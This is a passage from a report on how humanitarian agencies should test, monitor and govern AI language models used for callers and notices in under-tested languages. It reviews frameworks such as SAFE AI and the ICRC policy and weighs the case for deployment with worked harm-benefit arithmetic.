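Speakers of the language should check important translations before anyone sends them. One speaker can correct the text, and a second who has not seen the English can explain what it tells people to do. If the second speaker says to dissolve the salts in a cup of water and the English gives a different amount, the error is obvious. Translating the notice back into English with software is a weaker check, because the second translation can hide the first one's mistake by correcting it, or add a new one.

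For sensitive subjects, McElhinney and colleagues recommend fixed answers that an expert has checked, and a service without AI for high-risk topics such as mental health advice. A helpline could use a model only to identify a caller's question, then play a recording that speakers of the language have approved. This relies on the model's understanding of the language, which is usually better than its writing. The model could still misidentify the question, so the recording should begin by naming its subject and offering a way to reach a person.

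Callers must be able to reach that person even when speech recognition fails, so pressing a single key should be enough. The person who answers should speak the caller's language or have an interpreter available.

### Monitoring after launch

A system that passed its test can perform worse when the supplier updates the model or when different people start using it. If fighting drives Fulfulde speakers into an area where the agency has tested only Hausa and English, the old results don't cover the new callers. McElhinney and colleagues recommend reviewing performance every three months for higher-risk uses and every six months for others, with separate results for each group of users. They also recommend an immediate review after a supplier's update, after new displacement, or when staff start working around the system.

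An agency can keep its original test private and repeat it after every update. Speakers should also check live conversations, because the test will not include new problems. If they check 50 randomly chosen conversations a week, after six weeks they will have 300, enough to notice a rise in the error rate from 20% to 30% compared with an initial test of about the same size.

Contracts affect how much of this is possible. In *A Governance Framework for Humanitarians using AI*, McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) say that contracts should give organisations notice of important changes, the right to audit the system, and the right to leave with their data. For services that communities use, organisations should also be able to delay an update until they have tested it. McElhinney and colleagues say that organisations have reason not to buy from a supplier that refuses the basic terms.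 Because a small charity has little power to negotiate with a large AI company, they suggest that organisations press for better terms together.

### What current guidance requires

The two publications by McElhinney and colleagues form SAFE AI, a framework from the CDAC Network, the Alan Turing Institute and Humanitarian AI Advisory, produced with British government funding. It gives the clearest instruction on language among the guidance described here. Under the framework, organisations should test a system in the languages that affected people use, and should change the design or refuse to deploy it if it does not work in those languages. Community members must take part in testing higher-risk systems and those that communities use directly.

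SAFE AI is voluntary, however, and it leaves the test method to each organisation. It sets no minimum number of test items and no maximum error rate. Its developers plan to work on these in a second phase, along with independent audits. Until then, two agencies could both follow the framework even if one tested 20 messages in Somali and the other tested 500.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) adopted an AI policy in 2024. In a speech about the policy, *Adopting a Human-centred Approach to the Development and Use of AI*, Staehelin (2025) said that humans must remain in control of decisions affecting people's lives, rights and dignity. He also warned that biased data could make it harder for some groups to get aid, but did not mention testing by language. *How AI learns and what it misses* (2025), an article on the ICRC's blog, argues that such frameworks often don't address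 practical choices, such as which data to use.

The wider Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement has been preparing a resolution on digital technology for its Council of Delegates, which lists it as a draft in *Documents* (2026). The June 2026 draft, *Principled and accountable use of information and communication technologies*, lists "linguistic capacity" among 11 considerations in choosing technology. It calls for consultation with affected people and for monitoring, but does not require separate tests in each language.

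The heads of the UN agencies endorsed ten principles for the ethical use of AI in 2022. The principles include non-discrimination, human oversight and the participation of affected people, but they are too general to specify tests in particular languages. Large UN agencies also have their own policies and review processes. McElhinney and colleagues argue that even thorough internal processes do not produce results that others can compare across organisations.

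An organisation can therefore comply with most of this guidance without knowing its system's error rate in the languages its callers speak. Donors could change that by asking for the results in each language, the number of test items and the names of any untested languages.

### The dispute over deployment

Muki and Owolabi conclude that current models are not ready to monitor conflict without supervision. Ticona and Anastasopoulos warn against using general models in high-stakes crises without first testing them carefully on the task. Their strongest evidence comes from small open-weight models, so the best commercial models may perform better, but no one has shown that those models are safe for these uses in most African languages.

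People who favour deployment point to the number of people without help. The Star's *AI could help scale humanitarian responses* (2024) reported that over 117 million people were forcibly displaced that year. The International Rescue Committee was testing chatbots to expand Signpost, an information service that had already reached 18 million people. According to the Taipei Times (2024), the pilot covered Kenya and three other countries, and the chatbots answered in 11 languages. If people would otherwise get no information at all, waiting for a nearly perfect system also harms them.

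The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The IRC wanted to expand Signpost with AI only if it could do so safely, and Muki and Owolabi object only to unsupervised use. Another developer, DFS, reaches a similar position in Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) after using its GANNET system in Myanmar and the Occupied Palestinian Territories. Although people choose all of GANNET's sources, DFS still considers continuous human oversight essential. The harder disagreement is over what an organisation should do when it has too few speakers of a language to supervise the system.

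Whether an automated service is better than no service depends on how often it gives useful and harmful answers, and on how much good or harm those answers do. Suppose that of every 100 callers, 70 get a useful answer, 25 a useless one and 5 a harmful one. The service then does more good than harm only if a harmful answer is less than 14 times as bad as a useful one is good. A wrong answer about clinic opening times usually means a wasted journey, so a service giving those would probably be worth having, but one wrong answer about a child's medicine dose could easily outweigh 14 right ones.

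The result changes if there is another way to help. Suppose recorded messages would help 40 of the 100 callers and harm none. The automated service then helps 30 more people but harms 5, so it is the better choice only if a harmful answer is less than six times as bad as a useful one is good. Comparing the automated service with no service is therefore often a mistake, because radio, recorded messages, a human line with shorter hours or a service in a second language may all be possible.

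A trial can replace these assumed numbers with measured ones. The table suggests a comparison and a main measure for each use.

| Use | Compare the model with | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting conflict reports | Analysts working without it | Missed attacks and hours of work, by region |
| Forecasting violence | The agency's existing forecast or a simple statistical model | Missed escalations and false alarms, by country |
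| Translating notices | A human translation, or the message people receive now | Share of readers who can say correctly what to do |
| Ranking messages | Answering in order of arrival | Waiting time for real emergencies, by language |
| Answering callers | Recorded messages or the existing service | Right actions taken and harmful answers, by language |

The organisation should decide in advance what result would make it stop, and should involve the people who would bear the consequences in that decision. It should also follow up with callers who hung up early or never called again, because counting only completed calls would overstate how well the service works in languages where many callers give up.

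Until such results exist, the burden of proof should fall on the organisation that wants to deploy the system, because the people it might harm have the least power to complain. Limited uses are still reasonable now, such as answering questions about opening times if callers can press a key to reach a person, but unsupervised medical advice in a language that nobody has tested is not.
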